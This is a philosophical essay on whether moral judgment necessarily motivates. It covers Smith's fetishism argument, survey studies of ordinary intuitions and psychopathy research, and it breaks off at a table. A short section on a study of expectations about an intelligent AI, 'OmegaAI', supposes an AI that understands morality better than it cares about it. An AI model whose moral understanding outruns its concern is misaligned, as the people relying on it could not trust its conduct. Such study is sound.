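If Väyrynen is right, Ines can say "it's cruel, and I don't care" without misusing any word. Her listeners expect someone who says "cruel" to be against the act, and she tells them she isn't. She may still need to know what is bad for children, because Väyrynen's account allows the meaning of a thick word to include evaluations like the one Elstein and Hurka put inside "brave". But she doesn't need to be moved by that knowledge unless judging something bad already requires being moved.

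An internalist about "wrong" can accept all of this, since Väyrynen's account is about thick words. She could say that Ines knows the work is cruel and what it does to the children, but doesn't judge it to be wrong. The internalist would then have to explain why Ines, who can argue from the cruelty to the wrongness better than anyone else in the country, doesn't believe her own conclusion.

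## Whether externalism makes good people care about the wrong thing

Michael Smith's best-known argument against externalism is about good people rather than amoralists. Externalists say that Ines's moral judgments don't move her because she lacks a desire that most people have. Smith argues that the only desire externalists could have in mind would be a bad motive for good people to act on.

### The fetishism argument

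In *The Moral Problem*, Smith imagines a man who thinks he should vote for the libertarians and wants to do so. He argues about the election with a friend, who convinces him that it would be right to vote for the social democrats instead. If he is a good and strong-willed person, he will now want to vote for the social democrats. The argument then goes roughly like this:

1. When a good and strong-willed person changes her mind about what is right, her motivation reliably changes to match.
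2. Either the new judgment produces the new motivation by itself, or it needs the help of some further desire. Externalists have to choose the second explanation.
3. The further desire can't be the man's old desire to vote for the libertarians. It must be a standing desire to do whatever is right.
4. If this is how moral judgments move good people, then a good person wants to help her friends or to be fair only because she wants to do what is right and thinks that these things are right.
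5. But good people care about their friends and about fairness for their own sake. Caring only about doing right is "a fetish or moral vice".
6. So externalism is wrong about good people.

Smith thinks internalists avoid this problem. On his view, a rational man who judges it right to vote for the social democrats comes to want to vote for them without needing a general desire to do right.

The argument depends on an ambiguity in the phrase "wants to do what is right". Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, explains it with the philosopher W. V. Quine's example "I want a sloop". The speaker may want some sloop or other, or there may be a particular boat in the harbour that he wants. Philosophers call the first kind of desire *de dicto* and the second *de re*. In the moral case:

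- A de dicto desire to do what is right is a desire that, if an act is right, one does it. The idea of rightness is part of what the person wants.
- A de re desire to do what is right is a desire for the particular things that are right, such as a friend's recovery or a fair wage for a cleaner. The person needn't think of them as right to want them.

Someone can have the de dicto desire to do what is right without knowing what is right, or while being wrong about it. If she thinks that beating up homeless people is right, as in an example from Carbonell's *De Dicto Desires and Morality as Fetish* (2013), this desire will make her want to beat them up.

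Smith says that externalists give the good person "one thought too many". He takes the phrase from Bernard Williams, who imagined a man who can save his wife or another person, but not both. Williams thought we should hope that the man is moved just by the thought that she is his wife, without the further thought that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations. Smith thinks that a man who saved his wife only because it was right would be similarly distant from her.

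Carbonell points out that the cases differ. Williams's husband cares directly about his wife and has a further thought, whereas the externalist's good person is supposed to care only about rightness. The husband also hasn't changed his mind about anything, and Smith's argument is about people who have. And the further thought isn't always one too many. If the man could reach his wife only by driving his boat through twenty swimming children, she would presumably want him to consider whether that is permissible.

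### What the further desire has to explain

Smith later explained that by a "good and strong-willed" person he meant someone whose motivation reliably follows her moral judgments. That makes his first step true by definition, and Lillehammer says that an externalist need not explain it further, because we don't call people good and strong-willed unless their judgments motivate them. But we can still ask what makes such people's motivation follow their judgments, just as we can ask why a sound sleeper sleeps soundly.

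Strandberg (2007) answers in *Externalism and the Content of Moral Motivation* that an ordinary de re desire is enough in most cases. His example is a woman who wants to help people in need but refuses to give money to beggars because she thinks they will spend it on drugs. When she learns that they won't, she judges that giving is right and wants to give. The desire she already had to help people in need explains the change. The voter's friend may likewise have convinced him that the social democrats would do more for the things he already valued.

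The case is harder when the friend convinces him that he has been valuing the wrong things. Even then, Strandberg argues, he may already have some desire that fits his new values. Someone who gives up egoism, for example, was usually somewhat inclined to help people already. But some people will have no such desire, and for them externalists may need to appeal to the desire to do whatever is right.

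Strandberg doesn't think cases where someone changes her basic values are a problem for externalists. A fully good person already recognizes what makes acts right, so she never has to change her basic values. Someone who has to change them was mistaken before or is mistaken now, and we needn't expect her motives to be ideal. This reply seems too quick. Suppose a woman grows up believing that only her own countrymen matter, becomes convinced that this is wrong, and starts sending money abroad. We may admire her partly because she was able to change, so it would be awkward for externalists if her motive were a vice.

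Smith also assumes that the judgment comes first and the motivation follows. Some externalists argue that the order is often different. They draw on dual-process models from psychology, on which people reach some moral judgments through emotional reactions and others through reasoning. If the voter's friend made him angry with a story about a neighbour who couldn't afford an operation, the anger could have produced both his new judgment and his new motivation, as the photograph of a starving child did for Ruth's brother.

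This explains many real changes of mind, but not those of the good person who acts on an unemotional argument. Kauppinen accepts that his common-cause explanation covers only some changes. He thinks moral beliefs formed in other ways may move people through their rationality if they understand how those beliefs bear on what they have reason to do. Otherwise, he thinks, such beliefs may move them only through a desire to do what is right.

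### Wanting to do right and caring about people

David Copp imagines a woman, Dena, who cares about her friends' and family's well-being and wants others to treat them fairly. She then acquires a desire to do whatever is right, while keeping all her old concerns. Copp sees no reason to think less of her. Lillehammer agrees that externalists can attribute direct concerns to good people, and adds that people can acquire new ones, as when a man indifferent to human life comes to care about it after seeing the horrors of war. *Externalism, motivation, and moral knowledge* grants that realists like Brink must say that virtuous people have a general desire to do what is right, but answers that such people can also care directly about justice.

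Svavarsdóttir also thinks that good people have both kinds of desire, but she accepts part of what Smith says about them. In a passage that Carbonell quotes, she writes that she would hesitate to hold someone up as a moral ideal if his desire to be moral never led him to care about anything for its own sake.

This reply refutes Smith's fourth step. A desire can explain how someone's motivation changes without being the source of everything she cares about. The voter's wish to do right may explain why he changed parties, even though his love for his children doesn't come from that wish.

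Zhang (2021), in *Why de dicto desires are fetishistic*, tries to rescue the argument by switching to R. Jay Wallace's definition of a fetish as an interest in something that doesn't merit such interest. Zhang's example is Bob, who is erotically attached to his shoe collection. Bob has a shoe fetish even if he also cares about other things. Likewise, if rightness itself isn't worth caring about, Dena has a moral fetish, however much she loves her friends.

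Zhang's argument that rightness isn't worth caring about starts from the idea that a good person does an act for the same reasons that make it right. If one of her reasons for helping a stranger is that helping is right, then its rightness is part of what makes helping right. That is absurd, so rightness can't be one of her reasons, and Zhang concludes that it isn't worth aiming at.

One could deny that the two sets of reasons are the same. Carbonell cites Stephen Darwall's view that a wrong act violates a demand that others may legitimately make of us, and that this is a reason to avoid it in addition to the harm it does. But even if Darwall is wrong, Zhang's conclusion doesn't follow. A juror's concern to convict only the guilty can make her examine the evidence carefully, even though the defendant's guilt isn't a further piece of evidence. A desire to do right can similarly make someone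 look for the reasons that bear on an act and take them seriously.

### When the direct concern is missing

Sometimes the desire to do right is the only good motive a person has. Lillehammer describes a woman whose affection for her husband has temporarily faded and who meets someone charming at a party. She judges that an affair would be wrong because of her husband's feelings, though at the moment she doesn't care about them. Her general desire to do right stops her. It would be better if she cared about him, but that is no objection to the desire that kept her from hurting him.

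Jonas Olson gives a milder case, which Bosco (2025) describes in *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?*. A host invites a self-absorbed friend to a party only because it would be wrong to make him sad by leaving him out. Olson calls the desire to do right a "safety device". He thinks a perfectly good person would never need it, because her direct concerns would always be strong enough.

Carbonell disagrees with him about perfectly good people. She considers a painter who becomes convinced that morality requires him to give up his art. Devotion to painting involves years of habit, skill and feeling, and if it disappeared as soon as he was convinced, we might doubt that he had ever been devoted. Until his other desires change to fit his new belief, he has to rely on his desire to do right. So a good person might need that desire as a safeguard because she has an admirable devotion to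 other things.

Some of the other examples are less convincing. Lillehammer imagines a father who reports his son for murder, knowing that the state will execute him, and asks why a good father should need a direct desire to send his son to his death. But the father could have the right kind of de re concern without that desire, by caring directly about the victim or about the people his son might kill next.

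Bosco compares morality with health. Haley wants to eat whatever is healthy and relies on dietitians to tell her what that is, and nobody faults her for not caring about oat bran for its own sake. But oat bran is only a means to the health she does care about, and Smith complains that externalists treat friends in much the same way. Bosco's other case is better. Sean, like Smith's voter, becomes convinced that he should vote for the social democrats, although a libertarian government would make him richer. He votes for them because it is right. Someone who did so out of concern for the people the party would help might be more admirable, but it is hard to see Sean's motive as a vice.

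The desire to do right can also help people who don't know what is right. Carbonell gives the example of a voter who has to decide whether to support raising the minimum wage, when economists who care about the poor disagree about it. Her desire to do right makes her look for information and think before she votes. But a direct concern for poor people would probably do the same. The general desire is harder to replace when someone is unsure what matters, and not just what works. A man who wonders whether the suffering of fish matters can't just rely on his concern for fish, because he is wondering whether he should have any.

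But the desire to do right as such can lead people to act wrongly when their moral beliefs are false. Huckleberry Finn believed that he ought to turn Jim in, and he might have done it if he had cared more about doing right as such. Cases like his have helped the fetishism charge to spread. According to *What is moral fetishism?*, many philosophers now use the charge against Kant's view that an act deserves moral praise when the agent does it because it is right. Even if Huck deserves more praise than Sean, this doesn't show that externalists are wrong about what moved either of them.

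### Wanting to have the right desires

Externalists could also do without the desire to do whatever is right. Copp suggests that a good person might be disposed to want whatever she comes to believe is right. James Dreier calls such a person morally suggestible, but thinks this model fails when she is unsure what is right. He prefers to give her a second-order desire, a desire *to desire* to do what is right.

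Zhang (2021), in *Motivational Internalism and the Second-Order Desire Explanation*, explains this with the example of someone who wants a rewarding career and chooses medicine. To have that career, she must develop other aims, such as relieving her patients' suffering. Dreier thinks moral motivation can develop in a similar way. David judges that it is right to stop using chimps in medical research, and his second-order desire makes him want to stop. His new desire doesn't depend on stopping being right, so it isn't a mere means to doing right.

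According to Bosco, Smith would answer that wanting to have the right desires is just as self-absorbed as wanting to do right. Dreier replies that nobody could reasonably object to a person who doesn't yet know what makes acts right but hopes that, when she finds out, it will move her. That seems fair, since a pregnant woman may hope that she will love her baby, and this doesn't make her love any less direct when it comes.

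Dreier's model has more difficulty explaining how people lose desires. Smith's voter not only comes to want to vote for the social democrats but also stops wanting to vote for the libertarians. If that older desire no longer depended on his thinking it right, it might remain. Dreier could add a second desire, to be rid of desires that conflict with what is right. Or he could accept that old desires often fade slowly, as the painter's do.

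Zhang objects instead that the model turns into a kind of internalism. Rational people tend to make their desires more coherent, and someone who wants to keep her promises, treat her friends well and avoid hurting people would have a more unified set of desires if she also desired to desire what is right. So any rational person would have the second-order desire, and her moral judgments would necessarily move her. But this argument assumes the person already has several moral desires. Ruth has none, and the second-order desire might make her desires less coherent, because it would conflict with her other aims. So Dreier can still say she is rational.

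### Whether internalists face the same charge

Suppose Tomas has never felt anything for fish. A careful argument convinces him that it is wrong to buy fish that suffocated on deck, and he stops. He accepts that their pain is what makes it wrong, but he still feels nothing when he thinks about it. On Smith's view, his judgment gives him a direct desire not to buy the fish, but that desire isn't a concern for the fish. If someone asked Tomas why he stopped, his truthful answer would be that he came to think it was wrong, and an externalist's good person would give the same answer.

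Smith can reply that Tomas's desire came from a rational tendency toward coherence, which isn't a desire to do right and which Tomas needn't think about. But Copp can say the same about the disposition he describes, to want whatever one believes is right. Smith counts the tendency as part of being rational and Copp counts the disposition as part of being good, and nothing in Tomas's story shows which of them is correct.

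Smith's analysis of rightness may make things worse for him. On this analysis, Tomas's judgment is about what he would want himself to do if he were fully rational. If his new desire comes from that thought, it seems no more directly about the fish than a desire that comes from a thought about rightness. Strandberg understands Alexander Miller to argue that Smith can't explain how moral judgments give people de re desires, and notes that the fetishism argument would then defeat Smith's own view.

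Lillehammer accuses Smith of a different fetishism. On Smith's view, a person who isn't moved by her moral judgment is irrational, however terrible the judgment is. Suppose someone becomes convinced that morality requires drowning disabled babies, but can't bring himself to want to. Lillehammer denies that this person must be irrational. Smith could answer that the person is irrational but better for being so, as Huck perhaps is. But then Smith can't also treat being moved by whatever one judges right as the mark of a good person.

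Noncognitivists have an easier answer for most cases. Strandberg describes a version on which judging an act right is wanting to do it because of its features, so the judgment already includes the concern that Smith looks for. This doesn't help much with Tomas, though. A noncognitivist has to say either that Tomas hasn't yet judged buying the fish wrong, although he has given it up for that reason, or that he can judge it wrong without caring about the pain.

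Smith's argument does rule out a version of externalism on which good people care only about doing right. It also shows that Brink's appeal to sympathy can't fully explain moral motivation, because people like Tomas sometimes act on a new moral belief before they have any sympathy for those it concerns. Externalists can explain this by a desire to do right, but Lillehammer offers the simpler possibility that moral beliefs sometimes, but not always, cause new desires directly, and that a person whose belief doesn't cause one isn't always irrational. Tomas's belief could then have moved him without any general desire to do right, and Ruth could have the same kind of belief about famine relief and still not care.

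## What people without philosophical training say about unmotivated moral judges

Most internalists hold that their view follows from our concept of moral judgment. If so, ordinary speakers should have the concept too, and their reactions to people like Ruth are evidence about it. Philosophers often have a theory to protect, which may make their own reactions less trustworthy, so Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2014), in *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, suggest asking people who have no such theory. If a large majority readily say that someone like Ruth makes moral judgments, internalists have probably been reading their theory into the concept, and the same is probably true of externalists if a large majority refuse to say so.

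### A psychopath who says he knows

Shaun Nichols published the first experiment of this kind in 2002. He told 26 undergraduates about John, a psychopathic criminal of normal intelligence who has hurt and killed people for their money. John has no emotional reaction to hurting others, and says he knows it is wrong but doesn't care. When Nichols asked whether John really understands that hurting others is morally wrong, 85% said yes. Nichols took this as evidence against Smith's claim that moral judgments motivate anyone who is practically rational.

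Björnsson and colleagues repeated the experiment word for word with 93 people online, and only 48% said yes. Among 40 American college students, 50% did. They also found faults in the design that would matter even if the original result had been replicated. Nichols didn't specify that John is practically rational, and a man who feels nothing when he hurts people might still be slightly inclined not to hurt them. Readers may also want to hold a murderer responsible, and so credit him with whatever understanding blame requires. Finally, internalism is usually a claim about what people judge or believe, and someone might "understand" that an act is wrong just by knowing that it counts as wrong.

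### Whether Anna could think she ought to give

Strandberg and Björklund (2013), in *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, tried to test the main kinds of internalism separately. Their 176 participants were nearly all students, and none had taken a course that covered the subject. In the simplest of six stories, Anna watches a television programme about a famine in Sudan and isn't at all motivated to give money. Participants then answered whether she could think she is morally required to give. In other versions Anna is mentally healthy, apathetic, deeply depressed or a psychopath, and the last story is about a society in which nobody is ever motivated to give to the starving.

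In the simplest story, 76% said that Anna could think she was required to give, which counts against simple internalism. The answers about the other Annas count against conditional internalism. Of the respondents, 79% said yes about the depressed Anna, 79% about the healthy Anna, and 60% about the apathetic Anna. If people thought that only some impairment could separate moral judgment from motivation, they should have said yes about the depressed Anna and no about the healthy one.

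For the indifferent society, the figure was 72%. A communal internalist could reply that these people's other moral judgments may still move them, since giving to the starving is only one duty. Strandberg and Björklund therefore asked another 101 students about a society whose members classify acts much as we do but are never motivated to do anything they classify as required. Lenman found a similar case, his planet Amorality, preposterous, but 82 of the students thought that the society's members could really believe they had these duties.

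The psychopath was the only case in which most participants said no, with 42% saying yes. Participants who had studied some philosophy split almost evenly, 42 to 40, while those who had studied none said no by 58 to 31. Strandberg and Björklund suggest that those without philosophy doubted whether anyone who can't empathize makes moral judgments. This seems plausible, because most of the same people said yes when Anna was healthy but had no motivation. Perhaps ordinary speakers connect moral judgment more closely with feeling for others than with being moved to act.

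The word "could" makes all these answers harder to interpret. The famine stories don't indicate what Anna thinks about morality, so some participants may have said yes without thinking much about what a complete lack of motivation involves. Others may have said no because they found it unlikely, rather than impossible, that she thought she should give.

### Anna buys a phone

Strandberg and Björklund also ran further experiments with Björnsson and others, and the results point the other way. This time Anna is buying a phone. The shop has two identical ones at the same price, but if she takes the left one, $20 will go to starving children in Sudan. She thinks that not taking it would be a typical case of what she classifies as "morally wrong". Yet she has no impulse at all to take it, and feels no guilt afterwards. Like Ines with her two buttons, Anna would give up nothing by doing the right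 thing, so a selfish motive can't be outweighing a weak moral one.

In the main version, Anna lacks compassion and empathy. Of those asked whether she *understands* that it is wrong not to choose the left phone, 76% said yes. Only 46% said that she *believes* it, and 49% that she *herself thinks* it. Björnsson and colleagues then varied the explanation of her behaviour, and between 33 and 88 people answered each question.

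| Anna's situation | Understands that it is wrong | Believes that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She feels torn, but prefers the colour of the other phone | 85% | 80% |
| She is listless after a personal crisis | 81% | 70% |
| She lacks compassion and empathy | 76% | 46% |
| She classifies acts only by how most people use the words | 51% | 45% |
| The story gives no explanation | 55% | 36% |

The high figures for the torn Anna suggest that people were following the stories and not answering at random. Björnsson and colleagues propose that people expect a moral judgment to come with motivation by default, but accept one without it if something explains the absence. A personal crisis is a good explanation, so most people think the listless Anna still believes that her choice is wrong. A conditional internalist would predict roughly this result.

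The famine study did not find this. One reason may be that each participant answered questions about all the Annas. People who answer several similar questions in a row may try to be consistent, although participants still treated the psychopath differently. In the phone study each person read about only one Anna, which avoids the problem but makes the comparisons less precise. The gap between 46% and 36%, for instance, could be due to chance.

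An externalist can also explain the default. If someone says the ice is too thin to walk on and then walks across it, we doubt that she believes what she said, because we assume she wants to stay alive. If we learn that she is suicidal, we stop doubting. We don't conclude that beliefs about ice necessarily motivate people. Likewise, participants may assume that Anna has the ordinary wish to avoid wrongdoing, and doubt that she holds the moral belief when they see no sign of that wish and no reason for its absence.

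The researchers tried to prevent this by stressing that Anna classifies actions just as the rest of us do. But they also put "morally wrong" in quotation marks whenever she uses it, which may have suggested that she doesn't quite mean it.

They also considered whether people credit Anna with understanding in order to blame her. In another version, she tests a rifle by shooting a hiker instead of a cactus, and 58% said she understands that this is wrong. When she shoots at a motorcycle, 62% said so. So a much worse act didn't make people more willing to credit her with understanding. In the phone story, people's answers about her understanding were almost unrelated to how much they blamed her.

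### Whether "believes" means only "knows what others call wrong"

Hare's inverted-commas reading could explain why so many people say that the unmotivated Anna believes her choice is wrong. They may mean only that she knows everyone else would call it wrong. In the case used to test this, shown in the fourth row of the table, Anna calls murder and theft wrong only because most people in her society do. Still, 45% say she *believes* that her choice is wrong, almost exactly as many as for the Anna without empathy. Björnsson and colleagues conclude that answering yes to this question is weak evidence for externalism, since every theory allows that people can report what others condemn.

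But the answers about what Anna *herself thinks* are evidence against explaining away the externalist answers in this way. When she only follows other people's usage, the share who say that she herself thinks it wrong drops to 20%. This wording therefore screens out mere reports well, yet 49% still say that the Anna without empathy thinks her choice is wrong. Many of them must have meant more than that she knows other people's opinions. Björnsson and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they suggest that nearly everyone may have an internalist concept of moral belief.

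Shields (2016), in *Moral internalism, amoralist skepticism and the factivity effect*, tested the inverted-commas explanation with cases in which there was no moral consensus for the amoralist to report. In one, Jane is about to end a pregnancy because she doesn't want to be a parent. Her friend Sandy argues that this is wrong, though both agree that the question is controversial. Jane says that Sandy has convinced her but that she doesn't care at all about doing wrong, and she goes into the clinic. Other participants read a similar story about smoking marijuana. It would be odd to say that Jane "understands" that something is wrong if it isn't, so Shields kept only the answers of people who themselves thought the act was wrong. These 77 participants, out of 400, still tended to say that the amoralist understood that the act was wrong but didn't believe it.

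This is some evidence that "understands" doesn't just mean knowing the consensus, though Jane could still be reporting what people like Sandy think. Shields prefers another explanation, that people associate moral belief with guilt and regret. He told 139 people about a woman who knowingly pays $15 for headphones that should cost $150, or about someone who steals $20. Some read that the character *believes* the act is wrong, and others that the character *understands* this. Those who read "believes" expected slightly more guilt and regret, and the difference was clearer for the headphones than for the theft.

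### Thick and thin belief

Nearly all philosophers accept that anyone who knows something also believes it. People who say that Jane understands that an act is wrong but doesn't believe it seem to reject this, unless they mean something more by "believes" than philosophers do. Buckwalter and Turri (*In the Thick of Moral Motivation*, 2017) think that people do mean something more, and that the whole dispute between internalists and externalists rests on this ambiguity.

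On their account, a thin belief only requires representing something as true and storing it as information. A thick belief also requires something more, such as emotional endorsement, open avowal, or acting in ways that make sense if the belief is true. They give the example of Karen, whose parents taught her that the sun goes round the earth. She still accepts this, but in a physics exam she correctly marks as true the statement that the earth goes round the sun. She has this information but doesn't endorse it. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, nearly half the participants said that Karen knows the earth goes round the sun but doesn't believe it.

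Buckwalter and Turri tested for thick belief by asking whether a character "believes" that he ought to do something, and for thin belief by asking whether "at least on some level" he "thinks" so. One character, based on an example of Stocker's, is a politician who used to work hard for the poor but no longer has any motivation to help them. Another is a sandwich-shop worker who was always honest but starts lying about his overtime after his boss passes him over for promotion several times.

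| Character | Believes he or she ought to | Thinks so, at least on some level |
|---|---|---|
| Politician who now cares only about family and friends | 60% | 78% |
| Politician who won't help even at almost no cost | 46% | 69% |
| Politician who never supported the poor | 0% | 6% |
| Worker who lies about his overtime | 17% | 76% |
| Copy editor who has stopped correcting comma splices | 65% | 87% |

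People didn't say "on some level" of the politician who never cared, as they would have if the phrase were vague enough to apply to anybody. The researchers also asked whether each character still had any motivation and excluded participants who got this wrong, so hidden motivation can't easily explain the answers. The copy editor case shows that the difference isn't specific to morality.

The worker's case looks like the best evidence for two senses of belief, but a simpler possible explanation is that readers think he has decided that a boss who treats him so badly isn't owed the truth. In a further experiment, Buckwalter and Turri added to the story that he is aware of no morally valid reason against honesty. The share of people who said he believes he should be honest stayed low, at 16%, but the share who said he thinks so on some level fell to 55%, which isn't clearly more than half.

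They suggest that answers also depend on the kind of duty. Someone who has helped the poor for decades may have done enough, whereas years of honesty don't entitle anyone to lie. So a reader can accept that the politician still believes in helping because his past work shows enough motivation. This might be one reason the famine study, which was also about giving, got so many externalist answers. Buckwalter and Turri think another reason was its use of "thinks". But in the phone study "herself thinks" got almost the same answers as "believes", so "on some level" may have influenced the answers more than "thinks" did.

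The dispute is about more than words, even if "belief" has two senses. By Buckwalter and Turri's definition, openly avowing something is one way to have a thick belief in it. Ines avows at length that bonded labour is wrong but isn't motivated. So thick belief doesn't guarantee motivation unless we define it as belief that motivates. Noncognitivists and externalists would also disagree about whether Ruth's thin belief has the same content as a good person's belief that giving is right.

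### What a survey can show about necessity

Surveys are a poor way to confirm that moral judgment without motivation is impossible. If everyone denied that Anna believes her choice is wrong, they might all share an internalist concept of moral belief, or they might all think that people with moral beliefs are in fact almost always moved by them. Asking whether she *could* have the belief doesn't fully solve the problem, because people also use "could" to talk about what is likely.

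Surveys can more easily count against a conceptual claim. If competent speakers describe someone as judging an act wrong and not caring, and stand by this once they understand the case, their concept probably allows it. But a quick answer to a short story may not show what they would stand by. Smith, for instance, thinks we learn what a concept involves from the whole pattern of inferences a competent speaker is disposed to make. People who say that John understands might, on reflection, agree that his judgment lacks something essential. None of these experiments took participants through that reflection.

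An even split is also ambiguous. When 46% of participants say that Anna believes her choice is wrong, just under half may have an externalist concept and the rest an internalist one. Or each participant may have both concepts, and the wording may determine which one they use. Moral judgments themselves may also vary. Sackris (2021), in *Famine, Affluence, and Amorality*, argues that there is little reason to assume that all first-person moral judgments relate to motivation in the same way. In any of these cases, neither internalists nor externalists can claim that ordinary speakers obviously agree with them, though both have often relied on that claim.

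A version of internalism that rests on discoveries about moral psychology is harder to test by asking people without philosophical training, because people can use a word competently without knowing what such discoveries would reveal.

### Expecting intelligent machines to care

Other experiments concern what people expect of an agent when they know only how intelligent it is. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, ran nine preregistered studies with 3,895 people in all. In the main studies, British participants read about an AI system called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. Some read that the agent had very high or very low intelligence. Others read that its intelligence was very low at first and then rose greatly, because of a breakthrough in machine learning for OmegaAI or a pill for Tom.

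People expected the more intelligent agent to be more moral. This might only mean that they expected it to know more about morality, so in the last three studies Myers and Everett measured moral competence and moral motivation separately. Moral competence covered knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining why an act was right or wrong. Moral motivation covered concern to avoid harm, help others and be fair. Myers and Everett also told participants to understand intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are.

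In a study of 353 participants, describing the agent as high or low in intelligence had a very large effect on expected competence (partial η² = 0.50) and a smaller but still large effect on expected motivation (0.16). Partial η² is the share of the variation in ratings that the description accounts for, once the other factors in the design are set aside. When 362 people rated the agent before and after it became more intelligent, expected motivation rose by 1.07 standard deviations for OmegaAI and 0.56 for Tom. In the last study, 365 people rated directly how much the breakthrough would change the agent. On average, they expected competence to increase by 1.25 standard deviations for both agents, and motivation by 0.92 for OmegaAI and 0.89 for Tom.

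Myers and Everett describe the participants' expectation that intelligent agents will be morally motivated as resistance to the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. They note, though, that the thesis allows intelligence and morality to go together in practice. The studies show what people expect, but an expectation needn't come from a concept. Most people expect a tall man to be heavier than a short one without thinking that a light tall man is a contradiction. The participants also inferred moral motivation from intelligence, whereas internalists infer it from moral judgment and needn't hold that intelligent agents make any moral judgments. To test whether people's concept of moral judgment requires motivation, researchers would have to describe an OmegaAI that classifies an act as wrong but has no tendency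 to avoid it, and ask whether it really judges the act wrong.

If anything, the answers suggest that people can separate moral understanding from caring. They expected intelligence to raise competence more than motivation. In the last study, people who expected a larger rise in motivation also expected the agent to become more trustworthy. But among people who expected the same rise in motivation, those who expected a larger rise in competence trusted the agent slightly less. Perhaps they were imagining an agent that understands morality better than it cares about it.

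## Psychopathy and brain damage as tests of moral motivation

Ruth, Ines and Anna are invented, and philosophers disagree about whether such people are possible. A real example of an amoralist would avoid that disagreement, because whatever exists is possible.

Externalists have looked for real amoralists among psychopaths and people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobes. Psychopaths may hurt people without remorse, although most can say that hurting people is wrong. Some people with this brain damage begin to behave irresponsibly after years of ordinary life, but still reason well about how people ought to behave.

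Internalists cite the same people. Montello (2011), in *Rational Requirements for Moral Motivation*, describes how sentimentalists, who think that moral judgment depends on emotion, argue from psychopathy. They argue that psychopaths lack the necessary emotions and so don't make genuine moral judgments, which would explain why what they say about right and wrong doesn't move them. Refuting simple internalism therefore requires evidence that someone still makes moral judgments and separate evidence that these judgments don't motivate her at all. Most research on psychopaths concerns only the judgments.

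### Who counts as a psychopath

Researchers usually diagnose psychopathy with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which the psychologist Robert Hare (not the philosopher R. M. Hare) designed. An assessor interviews the person, reads the prison or hospital file, and gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of twenty traits. North American researchers usually require a score of 30 out of 40, and European ones often accept a lower score. According to Rodriguez (2025), less than 1% of the general population meets the criteria, compared with 15–25% of prisoners.

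Some of the traits concern feelings and dealings with other people, such as shallow emotion, glib charm and lack of remorse. Others concern how a person lives, such as impulsiveness, early behaviour problems and living off other people. An amoralist needn't have any of the traits in the second group. Ines, who has run a profitable vineyard for years, would probably score quite low on them. Conversely, a man can lose ten points and still reach 30, so some psychopaths may feel a little remorse. In *Psychopathy Unmasked*, Larsen (2025) criticises the science behind the diagnosis, which he thinks courts have misused.

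Even an ideal study of psychopaths would therefore involve a mixed group, and many studies don't include diagnosed psychopaths. Researchers often give questionnaires to students or members of the public and compare higher scorers with lower scorers.

### Telling moral rules from conventional ones

The experiment that philosophers cite most often uses a test first designed for children. The experimenter describes bad behaviour, such as hitting a classmate or talking in class, and asks whether it would be all right if the teacher allowed it. Neil Levy notes in *Psychopaths and blame* that children as young as three say talking would then be acceptable but hitting still wouldn't. They treat the rule against talking as conventional, because it depends on someone's authority, and the rule against hitting as moral.

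James Blair gave this test in 1995 to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. He expected the psychopaths to say that hitting, like talking in class, was wrong only because a rule forbade it. Instead they tended to say that everything on the list would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. They were also less likely than the other offenders to mention the victim's pain when explaining why hitting was wrong. Blair suggested that they really saw all the rules as conventional, but wanted to show the staff that they had learned them.

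Several philosophers concluded that psychopaths don't grasp what makes moral rules special, which suits internalists. But if the men were trying to look reformed, as Blair suggests, their answers are little evidence of what they understood. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, add that young people with psychopathic traits err in the opposite direction and treat most of the acts as permissible. It is hard to see why one emotional deficit would make adults too strict and young people too lax.

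Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, changed the test so that calling everything wrong wouldn't help. They told 109 prisoners that half the acts on a list would be wrong even if no rule, convention or law forbade them, and asked which ones. The total psychopathy score didn't predict how well the prisoners did, but IQ and some narrower groups of psychopathic traits did. The researchers concluded only that there isn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

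Their design makes a good result harder to fake, but it also makes that result weaker evidence that a prisoner makes moral judgments of his own. A prisoner who knew which acts other people condemn regardless of the law could get every answer right without condemning any of those acts himself. R. M. Hare thought amoralists use moral words in this way, which he called the "inverted commas" use.

### Dilemmas

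Cima and her colleagues used dilemmas with no standard answer that participants could simply repeat. They compared 14 psychopathic offenders in a Dutch forensic hospital with 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions. In one of the 21 dilemmas, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person. In another, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a footbridge. Most people accept diverting the trolley more readily than pushing the man.

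The psychopaths did too, and the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.81). They also scored about the same as the others on a questionnaire about how important it is to keep promises, not to steal, and so on. In a separate stress test, levels of the hormone cortisol rose significantly in both other groups but not in the psychopaths. Cima and her colleagues concluded that normal emotional responses aren't necessary for judging such dilemmas, and that psychopaths understand right and wrong but don't care.

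If that were established, externalists would have their amoralist. But the experimenters asked "Would you X?", which is a question about what someone would do, not about what is acceptable. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, found that among 102 students, psychopathic traits affected what people said they would do but not what they judged acceptable. This fits externalism well, though few students are psychopaths, and saying what one would do in an imaginary emergency isn't the same as being motivated to do it.

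Cima and her colleagues tested only 14 psychopaths, so they could also have missed a real difference. In four of the eleven dilemmas about harming one person to help others, the psychopaths said yes 20 to 40 percentage points more often. Later work, however, has given little sign of a large difference. Rijnders, van den Hoogen and colleagues tested 24 psychopathic patients and 28 controls in *Would you?* (2024), and did not find that the patients favoured sacrificing one person to save more. In *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a 2021 study of offenders, the total checklist score again had no link with moral decisions, but separate groups of traits were linked to those decisions in opposite directions. An overall score may therefore hide differences that cancel out.

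Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. The studies used dilemmas of this kind and tests of moral reasoning, based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory, in which people give or rank reasons for a decision. Reasons about general principles count as more developed than reasons about self-interest. The analysis left out the test that Blair used.

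| Measure | Correlation with psychopathy |
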